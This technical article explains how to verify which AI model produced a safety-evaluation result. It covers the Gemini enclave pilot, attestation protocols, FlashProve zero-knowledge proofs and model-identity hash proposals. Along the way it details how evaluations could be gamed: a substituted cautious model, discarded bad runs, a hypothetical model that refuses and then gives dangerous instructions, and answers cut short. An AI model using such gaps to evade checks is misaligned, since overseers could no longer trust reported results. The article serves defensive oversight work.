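Gemini ran on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, in a Google Cloud virtual machine that used Intel's enclave technology. AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues do not say how many prompts were in either set.

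They do not give any scores either. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The public therefore knows that the method ran on a real model, but not how safe the model was.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not the pilot. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes newer tests by the think tank Pour Demain, in which the GPUs' protected mode added 6.7% to the running time of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, and 11.1% in another test. The overhead rose to between 33% and 38% when the testers attached tools for reading the model's internal activity. The tools themselves accounted for only a small part of this. Most of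 it arose because they forced the main processor to send the GPU its instructions one at a time, and encryption slowed each exchange.

Even 38% would be tolerable for a safety test that runs once. The partners found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort than the computation.

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried the method once before, in 2024, with GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The model and the data were both public, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges, so neither side had a secret to protect.

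### What AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues describe an ideal enclave in which anyone can rebuild the software from public code (except the chip's own firmware) and get the same measurement. Each participant checks the attestation independently. The pilot fell short of this in several ways:

- AVERI could not inspect all the code. Making Gemini run entirely on open-source functions would have taken too much work, so some of Google's proprietary functions stayed in without a check against the agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
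- Outsiders cannot reproduce the enclave's operating system byte for byte, because each build uses private signing keys. Google does publish the expected measurements.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The last problem is awkward because enclave security depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the customer, and here the cloud provider was also the company being tested. In Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." That is probably true, but to believe it, AVERI had to trust Google's attestation service and Google code that AVERI had not read. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, with independent verification, would have removed part of the conflict of interest.

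### The missing links to the public model

Nothing in the technical report ties the weights in the enclave to the Gemini model that Google serves to the public. Trask and colleagues do not publish a hash of the weights or of either test set, and they do not describe any enclave output that contains one.

The attestation does not fill this gap, because it covers only the software. Modelwrap adds the weights' root hash to the measurement, but Trask and colleagues describe no such step. They say that "verification keys" entered the enclave with the weights but do not explain what the keys verify.

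They also speculate that an enclave could stop a future model from altering its own weights, because the hash would no longer match. A measurement taken at start-up cannot do this, because the chip does not repeat it while the machine runs.

Compared with the record for Tern, the pilot left most entries empty:

| Entry | What the partners published |
|---|---|
| Weights root | Nothing beyond the model's name |
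| Inference code | Names of the main programs, and expected measurements for the operating system only |
| System prompt and safeguard settings | Nothing |
| Test set root | A description of the prompts, with no hash or count |
| Scoring code | A version number for AILuminate's criteria; AVERI staff did the grading |
| Transcripts root | Nothing |
| Scores | Nothing |
| Evidence that the public endpoint uses the same weights | Nothing |

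The *Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Model Card* reports that Google ran its benchmarks through the AI Studio API, which is an endpoint. An outsider can therefore connect the card with the pilot only by the shared model name.

Google may well have used the same weights for both, since it had little to gain from substituting a more cautious model in a pilot with no public score. If a release depended on the result, Google would have a reason to substitute one. Keeping the prompts secret would not prevent this, because the developer always knows that a model in such an enclave is being tested.

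Ordinary safety tests often have this weakness too. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) explains that thousands of harmful prompts would normally trigger a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons sends them through channels the provider has approved in advance. A dishonest provider could route that traffic to a special model.

AVERI could have used Gao and colleagues' equality test to check for a substituted model. It would have added a few hundred harmless prompts to the enclave run, sent the same prompts to the public endpoint, and compared the answers. It could not have used the secret prompts, because sending them to the endpoint would have revealed them to Google. The test would probably have detected a different model, but it might have missed an 8-bit copy of the same model.

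The two systems could differ even if their weights matched. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines the system under test as a "complete, fixed instantiation" of a chatbot, including its entire workflow. Trask and colleagues do not say whether the enclave contained the filters and system prompt that public users get, so a full comparison would need a system manifest.

Adding the two most important hashes would have been easy. The weights fit on an 80 GB GPU, so the enclave could have hashed them in little more than a minute at the 1.2 GB per second that Meiklejohn and colleagues measured. The hash would not have revealed the model's size, which McCann-Sayles and Verma say can be highly sensitive. AVERI could also have published a salted Merkle root of its prompts without revealing any of them.

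AVERI could still publish that root, although it would now come after the results. Confirming which weights were tested is harder. Unless the enclave recorded their hash during the run, readers would have to trust Google that any hash it publishes now matches the weights it loaded.

### A result signed together with its hashes

*Attestable Audits*, by four researchers at the University of Cambridge, had already described how to supply these links in 2025. Its protocol has three parts, each in a fresh enclave:

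1. **Preparation.** If the audit needs a smaller model, the developer uploads the encrypted weights and the enclave quantizes them. It signs the hashes of the original and the quantized version, which shows that one came from the other.
2. **Audit.** The developer uploads the encrypted weights. The auditor uploads the encrypted test code and data, on which it has agreed with a regulator. The enclave runs the test, signs the overall result together with the hashes, and publishes it in a transparency log.
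3. **Use.** A new enclave fetches the signed result from the log. The developer then loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if its hash differs from the audited one. Otherwise, each answer comes with a signature that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

For Tern, the signed audit result would look roughly like this:

```
attestation
  measurement      enclave software
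  model hash       a41f09c2
  test hash        58c3e07d    scoring code and test set T
  result           97% refused
  signature        made with the hardware's key
```

Unlike Tern's record alone, the enclave's signature shows that the listed weights produced the listed transcripts, provided the reader trusts the hardware and the measured software. The third part of the protocol would then connect the tested weights to those used to serve users, but the Gemini pilot did not include this part.

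The pseudocode for the audit mistakenly has the enclave sign only the two hashes and publish the result separately, although the text makes clear that the signature should also cover the result. A program that followed the pseudocode exactly would let someone attach any score to a genuine signature.

The model hash should also cover everything that changes the weights' behaviour. In Duddu and He's design, the enclave hashes the base weights and an adapter together at startup, then signs each output along with that hash, the inputs and the system prompt.

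*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that a signature on a sampled answer shows only that the answer came from a machine in a particular state, not that the model would give the same answer again. A developer could therefore run a test ten times and publish only the best signed result, or switch off an enclave in the middle of a run that was going badly.

The Cambridge protocol could make this harder, because each enclave publishes an attestation before anyone loads a model into it. If every audit had to begin with a public log entry, readers could count the runs that produced no result and ask why.

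### What the audit cost on Llama 3.1

The Cambridge prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. To save memory, the researchers used 4-bit weights. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarization and toxic answers:

| | Enclave, 4-bit | Same number of processor cores, no enclave, 4-bit | GPU, no enclave, 16-bit |
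|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the researchers' own figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference, mostly because ordinary processors run language models slowly. The researchers put the cost at 21.7 times, but that ratio comes from the middle column, which has no enclave.

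At the enclave's speed, generating 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take 30 hours and cost about $12. The GPU would take 17 minutes. Thirty hours might be acceptable for one safety test, but a chatbot that produces fewer than two tokens per second would be too slow to use, so the third part of the protocol needs faster hardware.

The researchers expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times, but noted that enclaves could not yet span several GPUs. That hardware now exists, and Pour Demain's 2026 tests on eight GPUs found an overhead of 6.7% in ordinary use.

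The model's knowledge score was about as low without an enclave, so the drop comes mainly from the 4-bit weights and a smaller limit on text length. If the developer audits a quantized model and serves the original, the audit score only approximates the original's score.

Readers also have to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. The researchers suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so readers can choose whose signature to believe. But the weights and test data would then pass through more machines, and a breach of any one enclave would be enough to leak them.

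### Fixing the model and the test in advance

A correctly signed result can still mislead if the developer fitted the model to the test or the evaluator fitted the test to the result. To rule this out, they have to publish their commitments in the right order:

1. The developer logs the hash of its system manifest before it can learn any of the test items.
2. The evaluator logs the salted root of the test set, the hash of the scoring code and any pass mark before it sees any answers.
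3. The test runs, and the signed result includes the hashes from both sides.
4. The evaluator publishes the result, whatever it is.

The developer and the evaluator can log their hashes in either order, because a salted root reveals nothing about the prompts. The log's timestamps show whether both logged their hashes before the test.

Suppose an evaluator gives Tern 1,200 requests and Tern refuses 970, or about 81%. If the evaluator has not yet committed to a test set, it can drop 200 of the requests that Tern answered and log the remaining 1,000. The refusal rate is then 97%, and every inclusion proof still passes. Committing to a Merkle root of the test set before the evaluation would have fixed all 1,200 requests.

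*Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark that tests the limits of models' knowledge, took similar precautions. It hashed the test files, model settings, prompts and grading code before scoring, and accepted a set of answers only if the dataset's hash matched and no question was missing. A sceptic would also want a timestamp showing that the hashes were made before scoring.

In the Gemini pilot, keeping AVERI's prompts secret gave some of the protection that a commitment would. If Google never saw the prompts, it could not have trained on them, whichever weights it loaded. It could still have chosen an unusually cautious version, since a developer knows without seeing the prompts that a safety test will ask about weapons and self-harm. And without a test set root, the public would have had to trust AVERI not to drop inconvenient prompts from any score it published.

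### Keeping test items fresh

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can have a valid cryptographic certificate for its results on known test data and still do much worse on fresh data. The paper's remedy is to draw new test items for each audit that are independent of both the model and its training data. Public benchmarks do not meet this standard, and neither does a private benchmark if the developer learned much of it during an earlier audit.

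Testing models on fresh prompts requires a steady supply of them. AILuminate began with 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories, and MLCommons keeps reserves to replace those it retires. It plans to retire prompts when they no longer distinguish between safer and less safe models, and to record who wrote each new one, when and why. An independent assessment of 26 benchmarks gave AILuminate 75 points out of 100 for longevity, compared with a median of 5.

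Replacing prompts makes scores harder to compare, because models tested at different times may get different questions. Readers could tell from different test set roots that the test had changed, but not which version was harder. To measure the difficulty of each question, MLCommons is adopting item response theory, a statistical method used for exams such as the SAT.

A well-built enclave can let evaluators reuse prompts for longer because it keeps them secret from the model's developer, whereas sending them to an ordinary endpoint reveals them. AVERI could test several companies' models on the same prompts and publish one Merkle root for all the results, so that readers could see that the test was the same for every model.

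## FlashProve: proofs that an answer came from committed weights

Attestation convinces only readers who trust the chip maker and believe nobody has extracted the chip's keys. A zero-knowledge proof of inference needs no trusted hardware. The developer keeps the weights secret, publishes a commitment to them, and later proves that the committed weights produced a given answer. Enclaves take far less computation, and until recently nobody could produce such proofs for a large model in a reasonable time. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on November 2, introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that can do this for a 400-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

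### The statement being proved

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a paper about a competing system, writes the computation as y = F(W, x, r). With the commitment included, the developer proves that it knows values W and s for which

$$C = \text{Com}(W; s) \quad \text{and} \quad y = F(W, x, r)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| F | The model's architecture and exact arithmetic | Everyone |
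| C | The commitment to the weights | Everyone |
| x | The prompt | The developer and whoever checks the proof |
| r | The seed for random sampling | The developer and whoever checks the proof |
| y | The answer | The developer and whoever checks the proof |
| W | The weights | Only the developer |
| s | Random data that hides the weights inside C | Only the developer |

If the statement left out C, the developer could use any weights that produced y. FlashProve has no r because it does not cover random sampling.

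F must give exactly the same result every time, but ordinary inference does not, because rounding depends on the GPU and the batch. FlashProve therefore proves the computation of an integer version of the model, which uses lookup tables for the more complicated functions.

### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices of weights by lists of numbers. Someone who repeated every multiplication would need as much computing power as the developer, so proof systems check random combinations instead. Take a tiny matrix and input:

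$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix} \qquad Wx = \begin{pmatrix} 16 \\ 39 \end{pmatrix}$$

Once the developer has committed to the result, the checker picks two random numbers, say 10 and 3. Ten times the top row of W plus three times the bottom row gives (29, 22), and 29 × 5 + 22 × 6 = 277. Combining the entries of the result in the same way gives 10 × 16 + 3 × 39, which is also 277. A false result of (17, 39) would have given 287. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a checker who has the combined row needs about 16,000 multiplications instead of 67 million.

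When W is secret, the checker can't compute the combined row, so the developer has to prove that it agrees with the commitment. To make this possible, the developer encodes the weights and builds the Merkle tree over the encoded values. In a Reed–Solomon code, the developer treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and records its value at, for example, twice as many points as there are weights. Two different polynomials of this size agree at fewer than half of those points. If the developer used other weights, checking one random point would expose the change more than half the time, and the probability that 128 random points all miss it is below $2^{-128}$. Without the encoding, such a sample could easily miss a small change, as with Tern's blocks.

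The random choices come from a hash of everything the developer has committed to so far. The developer can't predict them, and anyone can check the finished proof later without contacting the developer. FlashProve also adds its own randomness so that the values it opens don't reveal the weights.

FlashProve is built on hash functions, so the recent doubts about elliptic curves do not affect it directly. Anthropic says it should also withstand quantum computers (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

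### Llama 4 Maverick on one GPU

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, the model whose leaderboard version differed from its release. The researchers converted a third party's published 4-bit weights to an integer model. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its expert layers sends a token through one of 128 subnetworks and through another that all tokens share, so a token uses only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters. FlashProve proves that the subnetworks that ran were computed correctly and checks that the token was sent to the right ones, without revealing which they were.

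孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, summarizes the measurements in the technical report. Encoding the weights and committing to them took about 39 minutes. After that, one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores proved a batch of 24 requests in about 223 seconds. Each request had a window of 1,024 tokens, so the speed was

$$\frac{24 \times 1024}{223} \approx 110 \text{ tokens per second}$$

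A single request took about 58 seconds. Requests in a batch take less time each because they share part of the work of checking the weights. Each proof is about 19 MB. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), an ordinary processor can check a proof in 17 seconds with 24 threads or 21 seconds with one thread.

Before FlashProve, only VerInf had produced proofs for Maverick. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that VerInf needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a much smaller machine, so the difference in speed is not all due to better methods. But its proof took up 93.6 GB and needed 17.7 hours to check, so hardly anyone would have checked it.

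According to Anthropic, proving takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference. The baseline was vLLM running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. The ratio was about 72 for the batch of 24 and about 94 at the highest load the researchers tested. Both figures count only vLLM's prefill, the stage in which a model processes existing text all at once. Generating an answer one token at a time usually takes more GPU time per token, so the ratio for a complete answer would probably be lower.

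### Which parts of an answer the proof covers

The figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the window, but by default each proof checks only one output token, the one right after the window. Each batch therefore checks 24 tokens, or about one token every nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a reply that the server has already produced. In Anthropic's test, this took no measurable extra time, and FlashProve checked about 39 reply tokens per second.

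Solberg's comparison of the two systems and 孙's summary give this picture:

| Stage of generation | Does FlashProve cover it? |
|---|---|
| Reading the prompt through all the layers | Yes, up to 1,024 tokens including the reply |
| Choosing the first token of the reply | Yes, it must be the model's highest-scoring token |
| Choosing the later tokens | Only with the optional setting, which uses a looser rule |
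| Random sampling | No |
| Deciding when to stop | No, a reply that someone has cut short passes as a shorter reply |
| Filters, classifiers and routing outside the model | No |

The looser rule can accept more than one token at the same position, so a dishonest provider could partly steer an answer. The missing stopping rule could also let a developer hide a failed safety test. If Tern refused in its first sentence but then gave the dangerous instructions, the developer could save only that sentence, and the proof would still be valid.

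The integer model also behaves slightly differently from the 16-bit original. Solberg reports that their highest-scoring tokens differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of Wikipedia text. Anthropic ran no task benchmarks on the integer model, so nobody knows how much the conversion would change a refusal rate. If a developer proves a test result for the integer model but serves the 16-bit one, the proof covers a slightly different model from the one people use.

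Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress" and acknowledges several other limits. The provider has to cooperate. It produces the proof after sending the answer, so a user could act on a tampered answer before anyone finds out. Anthropic's researchers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights, but they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. They did write a second, slower checker in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. The program that produces the proofs has no similar check, so people have to audit it by hand. A bug in that program could reveal something about the weights even if the checkers were perfect.

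### From small networks to Maverick

The idea of proving a test result in this way is older than FlashProve. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* demonstrated it in 2024 with a tool called ezkl, which converts a model into a circuit, a fixed list of arithmetic steps that a proof can cover. (A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no back-and-forth with the checker. FlashProve's proofs are zkSNARKs as well.) The developer made one proof for each test item. The paper described three ways to package them:

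- **A bundle of all the proofs.** Anyone can compute the score, or look for problems that the developer did not report, but the bundle reveals every output.
- **One proof that all the other proofs are valid.** This suits a blockchain, but it costs more to produce and still reveals the outputs.
- **One proof of the score alone.** The outputs stay secret, but the developer needs a new circuit for each kind of score, and somebody has to check that the circuit computes the score correctly.

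The models were small and included image classifiers, older language networks, and nanoGPT, a copy of GPT-2's design. The researchers ran nanoGPT on a sample of programming problems. A language model needed a separate proof for every token. The complete package for a handwritten-digit classifier was under 100 MB.

The paper also proposed to "predict, then prove", which means answering at once and making the proof later. FlashProve works the same way.

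Later systems handled larger models or longer answers. zkLLM, also from 2024, reached 13 billion parameters, at about 15 minutes per proof. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved every generated token for GPT-2 and Gemma 3, at about 174 and 86 tokens per minute respectively. *Sable* covers more of the answer than FlashProve does, including random sampling and the decision to stop, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. Solberg proved a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Depending on the model and length, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation.

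However, *Sable*'s proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so they suit open-weight models on other companies' servers, where a customer wants to know whether the host has quietly quantized the model. Anyone with the public weights can recompute *Sable*'s commitment, but outsiders can't recompute FlashProve's because it contains secret random data.

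*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Proving would have to become much more efficient again, but the gain needed is smaller than the one made since 2024.

### The cost of proving a safety test

Suppose a developer wants to prove 1,000 answers from a safety test on Maverick, and each prompt and answer together fit into 1,024 tokens. At 24 requests per batch, the test needs 42 batches:

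$$42 \times 223 \text{ s} = 9366 \text{ s} \approx 2.6 \text{ hours}$$

This is the added time on one H100. At an assumed price of $3 per hour, it would cost about $8. vLLM would need around two minutes of GPU time to read the same text. Proofs for Tern would take longer because each token uses all 70 billion of its parameters, about four times as many as Maverick uses per token. If the time grows in proportion, the proofs would take about 11 hours.

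The proofs would take up 19 GB. An auditor with enough memory could check 24 proofs at a time, one per thread, and finish in about 15 minutes. For a test that a developer runs once per release, these demands are trivial next to the work of training the model or writing good prompts.

Proving all user traffic is a different matter. Take a service that answers ten million requests of this size per day:

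| | 1,000-prompt test | Ten million requests per day |
|---|---|---|
| Added GPU time | 2.6 hours | 25,800 hours per day |
| H100s needed | 1, for an afternoon | About 1,075, running all the time |
| Size of the proofs | 19 GB | 188 TB per day |

vLLM would need about 15 H100s to read that much text. The developer would also use up its commitment in less than two days. Solberg gives a limit of 688,127 batches per commitment, which at 24 requests each is about 16.5 million requests. After that, the developer has to spend another 39 minutes making a new commitment.

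A developer could instead prove a random sample of its traffic. The 2024 paper suggested letting users challenge a provider to prove an answer they had already received. If a provider had used the wrong model for 1% of its answers, 300 random challenges would include at least one of those answers about 95% of the time, and the proofs would take about 50 minutes on one H100. The provider must not know in advance which answers users will challenge, and it has to keep enough data to prove any of them.

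An honest provider could fail such a challenge, because providers normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic and the integer version will sometimes produce a different token. A failed proof is good evidence of cheating only if the provider serves the integer version to its users.

### Checking samples of the computation

Several research groups have tried to make the checks themselves cheaper by examining only part of the computation behind an answer.

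Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check random paths through the network. The server builds a Merkle tree over all the intermediate values that it computed for an answer. The checker then does the following:

1. It picks one number in the model's output at random.
2. It opens that number and all the values that feed into it, and checks that the real weights turn those values into that number.
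3. It picks one of those values at random and repeats the check on it, until it reaches the prompt.

Checking a path always covers the late layers, where most of the differences appeared when the researchers compared the computations of different models. They had first considered checking isolated values, but a random check in an early layer would usually pass even if the model were the wrong one.

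This reduced the server's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on the image classifier ResNet-18 and on Llama-2-7B, the check always detected models that behaved very differently from the promised one. Several attempts to forge the intermediate values also failed.

In return, the method gives up exact correctness. Anchuri and colleagues aim to detect a model whose behaviour differs substantially, so their method may miss a fine-tune that answers dangerous requests but otherwise behaves normally. The method is also not zero-knowledge, because the server opens some of its intermediate values.

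CommitLLM, a protocol from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and LambdaClass, is for open-weight models on commercial servers. The provider runs its usual GPU software and records commitments along the way, which adds 12–14% to the work. A client who doubts an answer can audit it on an ordinary processor. A routine audit of Llama 70B takes 1.3 milliseconds per token, so a 1,000-token answer would take little more than a second. CommitLLM does not produce a full proof for each answer, so users are protected only if somebody runs the audits. Because it is designed for models with public weights, it would not help Tern's developer keep the weights secret.

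In *FlashProve-Next*, which is not an Anthropic project despite its name, Song (2026) objects to using any integer version of a model because it is not the model that companies serve. Song's system records the floating-point computation as it happens and makes zero-knowledge proofs about randomly chosen pieces of it. Each piece only has to be correct within the rounding error that the hardware could have caused, so an honest provider should always pass.

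The weakness is in how much cheating the system tolerates. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. A provider can also keep trying new proofs until it gets a lucky set of checks, and Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts. To keep the total risk below $2^{-40}$, the system needs enough checks to bring the chance for a single attempt down to about $2^{-105}$:

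| Share of wrong computation that the system must catch | Checks in each of three categories |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 105 |
| 20% or more | 327 |
| 10% or more | 691 |

The default is 50%. A provider could therefore skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the generated tokens, and still pass every time. Song argues that the default is enough to catch the usual ways of saving money, since a provider that switches to a cheaper model gets nearly all the computation wrong.

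That is reasonable for a customer worried about paying for one model and getting another. It is much weaker evidence for a refusal rate, because changing a few words can turn a refusal into an offer to help. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee. The paper reports full runs of the main proof on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

### Proofs beside Tern's record

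A reader of Tern's record cannot tell whether the listed weights produced the listed transcripts. If the developer attached a proof to each of the 1,000 answers, it could no longer substitute transcripts from a more cautious model. The reader could run the published scoring code on the proved answers and count the refusals. If the answers are too dangerous to publish, the developer could show them only to auditors, or prove only the score.

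The record would need an extra line for the commitment C, because the weights root a41f09c2 is computed from the original files and C from an encoded integer version of them. Outsiders can't compare the two, so someone with access to the weights would have to confirm that both come from the same weights. The developer should log C before the test, as with its other commitments.

If users later received proofs with the same C, they would know that those answers came from the tested weights, but not which weights produced any answer that came without a proof. A developer could use the committed weights for evaluators, who ask for proofs, and a cheaper or less cautious model for everyone else.

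Even a proved answer may not be the one the user saw. When a classifier blocks a request to a product like Fable 5, another model may answer it. The developer would also have to commit to the classifier and the fallback model and prove what each did.

Proofs also can't keep test questions secret from the developer, who needs them to compute the answers. The enclave in the Gemini pilot was meant to hide the questions. An evaluator who relies on proofs should therefore assume the developer has seen the whole test and write new questions for the next one.

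The proof is valid whether the test is good or bad. As 孙 describes, Anthropic suggests that a company could prove a negative result before releasing new software, for example that a certain model used at least a million tokens looking for flaws in the code and found none. At 110 tokens per second, the proofs would take about two and a half hours. They would show that the model had made the attempt, but a company that preferred not to find flaws could use the million tokens on vague questions.

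## Proposals and rules for publishing model identities

An enclave or a cryptographic proof can tie an answer to a hash, but this helps readers only if the developer publishes the hash. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (August 2026), Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister when the country set up its AI Evaluation Center, proposes a way to make such hashes routine. Tang points out that software makers can list a product's components with a hash of each, and that any two copies with the same list have the same content. Leading AI models are released without such a list, so "Model 4.5" today and "Model 4.5" tomorrow could be different models.

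Tang suggests three steps:

1. The developer puts an identity hash in the name of every version it deploys.
2. An enclave makes a permanent record of the tests behind the system card, with complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
3. The developer places an identical copy of the deployed system in escrow and fixes in advance when the public will get it. People can then check the hash and the transcripts for themselves.

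The post is about a page long and leaves most of the details open.

### A hash in every model name

Under the first step, programs might send requests to "tern-a41f09c2" instead of "tern". Eight characters are too few, because they hold only 32 bits. A dishonest developer could find two versions with the same eight characters in about $2^{16}$ (65,000) attempts, for example by trying different salts in the manifest. An ordinary computer could do this in less than a second. The name should contain all 64 characters or lead to a public record that does.

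Tang does not specify what the hash should cover. A hash of the weights alone would not distinguish Claude Fable 5.1 from Claude Mythos 5.1. A hash of the whole system manifest would, but it would change with every filter repair, and customers' programs would then request a name that no longer existed. A more practical scheme would keep a short name for requests and return the full manifest hash with each answer. An evaluator of "chat-latest" could then report which version they had tested.

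Tang also wants outsiders to be able to replay a version's answers with deterministic inference. Nobody outside the company can run the model while its weights are secret, but if the endpoint were deterministic, anyone could send it the same request every week and compare the answers. A single changed word would show that the provider had changed something, though perhaps only the type of GPU. Gao and colleagues' statistical test needs hundreds of answers to detect a change. Identical answers would be weaker evidence that nothing had changed, since a small fine-tune might not affect that particular request.

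### A permanent record of the tests

The enclave record would fill the largest gap in Tern's reference tree by showing that the listed weights produced the listed transcripts. Tang links to the Gemini pilot as an example, but the pilot's partners published no hash of the weights or the test sets, so the enclave record would have to contain more than theirs did.

An enclave also suits only some of the tests in a system card. It can easily run 1,000 fixed prompts and save the answers, but it cannot record everything people do in an expert trial on biological weapons. A system card should therefore mark which results come from an enclave. It should also give the manifest hash for each configuration, since a card usually covers several.

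### Who would hold the weights?

Tang names no escrow holder, and each of the obvious candidates has a drawback:

| Holder | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | No extra copy for thieves to steal | It could lose the files or refuse to release them |
| A government institute | Technical staff and legal powers | Foreign developers may not trust it with their weights |
| A commercial escrow company | Experience with storing source code | It would become a target for state hackers |

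Splitting control of the weights would prevent any single holder from leaking them or blocking their release. The developer could encrypt the weights, store the encrypted file in several places and divide the key among organizations that do not trust each other. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer draws the line y = 7 + 4x and gives each of three holders one point on it, (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two holders can reconstruct the line and find the key, which is its height at x = 0. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can have any height at x = 0. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders and very large numbers.

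Another problem is that nobody can tell an encrypted copy of Tern from 140 GB of encrypted random data. The enclave that runs the safety test could solve this by encrypting the weights itself and signing the hash of the encrypted file together with the test result. Readers who trust the hardware would then know that the escrowed file contains the tested weights.

The escrow must also include the tokenizer, the serving software and the safeguards, because outsiders need them to rebuild the system. Even then, they may need the same type of GPU to reproduce the transcripts word for word, which could be hard to find after several years.

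### When would the public get them?

Tang's example of a trigger is the point at which "public models already dominate on all tracked risks". If $e_i$ is the escrowed model's score on risk i, and $p_i$ is the best score of any public model, the condition is

$$p_i \ge e_i \quad \text{for every risk } i$$

Take these invented scores, where a higher number means a more dangerous ability:

| Risk | Tern | Best public model |
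|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 40 | 55 |
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 65 |
| Acting without supervision | 30 | 50 |

Tern stays secret because of the middle row. If the makers of public models deliberately left material about cyberattacks out of their training data, Tern could stay secret indefinitely. The scores can also go out of date, since people may find better ways to use an old model. Someone would have to test Tern again just before its release, because nobody can take back weights once they are public.

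A sensible addition would be a fixed date for an auditor to open the escrow privately, regardless of the scores. The auditor could hash the weights and rerun a sample of the test years before the public gets the files.

Until the release, the public can check that the same hash appears in the model's name, the enclave's record and the escrow receipt. This does not show that the endpoint uses the weights with that hash, because a provider can put any hash in a name. To check that, users need an attested server like Tinfoil's or zero-knowledge proofs like those FlashProve now produces. Tang suggests such proofs for the period before the release.

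### Committing every checkpoint

Tang's hashes would cover only deployed versions, so they would not have revealed the 27 private variants of Llama 4. A working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, goes further. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how rival states such as the US and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. One of its example rules would make developers commit to every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), the training data used along the way, and all the software around the model. At least one independent body would receive the commitments but not the files.

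A developer could leave a checkpoint out, so Cankaya adds a check for missing ones. Devices on a data centre's network cables would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors, who would later pick some at random. The developer would have to produce the matching data in a sealed environment inside its own data centre, where both sides' computers would repeat the computation. A secret fine-tune would leave traffic that none of the declared models could reproduce.

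Tang relies on enclaves for the test record, but Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust the companies that make the chips. Cankaya's alternative design requires guards, sealed rooms and regular inspections, which would be excessive for an ordinary system card. Cankaya calls it a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes.

Two points in the paper apply to any system of published hashes. A mismatch does not reveal its own cause, which could be cheating, faulty software or a single bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The parties should therefore agree beforehand on how to investigate one. Cankaya also uses a simple condition for deterring a cheat who wants to stay hidden:

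$$\text{chance of getting caught} \times \text{cost of getting caught} > \text{gain from cheating}$$

If an auditor opens one escrowed version in twenty, the cost of getting caught has to be more than twenty times the gain.

### An Internet-Draft, not a standard

The draft by Sharif proposes a chain of signed records that ends with each answer a user receives:

```
training data      Merkle root of the documents
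weights            hash of the weights
quantized weights  hash of the smaller version (if any)
deployment         weights hash, signing key, hardware attestation
answer             hashes of prompt and answer, weights hash, time
```

Each record contains the hash of the previous record. The provider sends a hash of the model's weights in a header with every answer, so customers could keep using a short model name.

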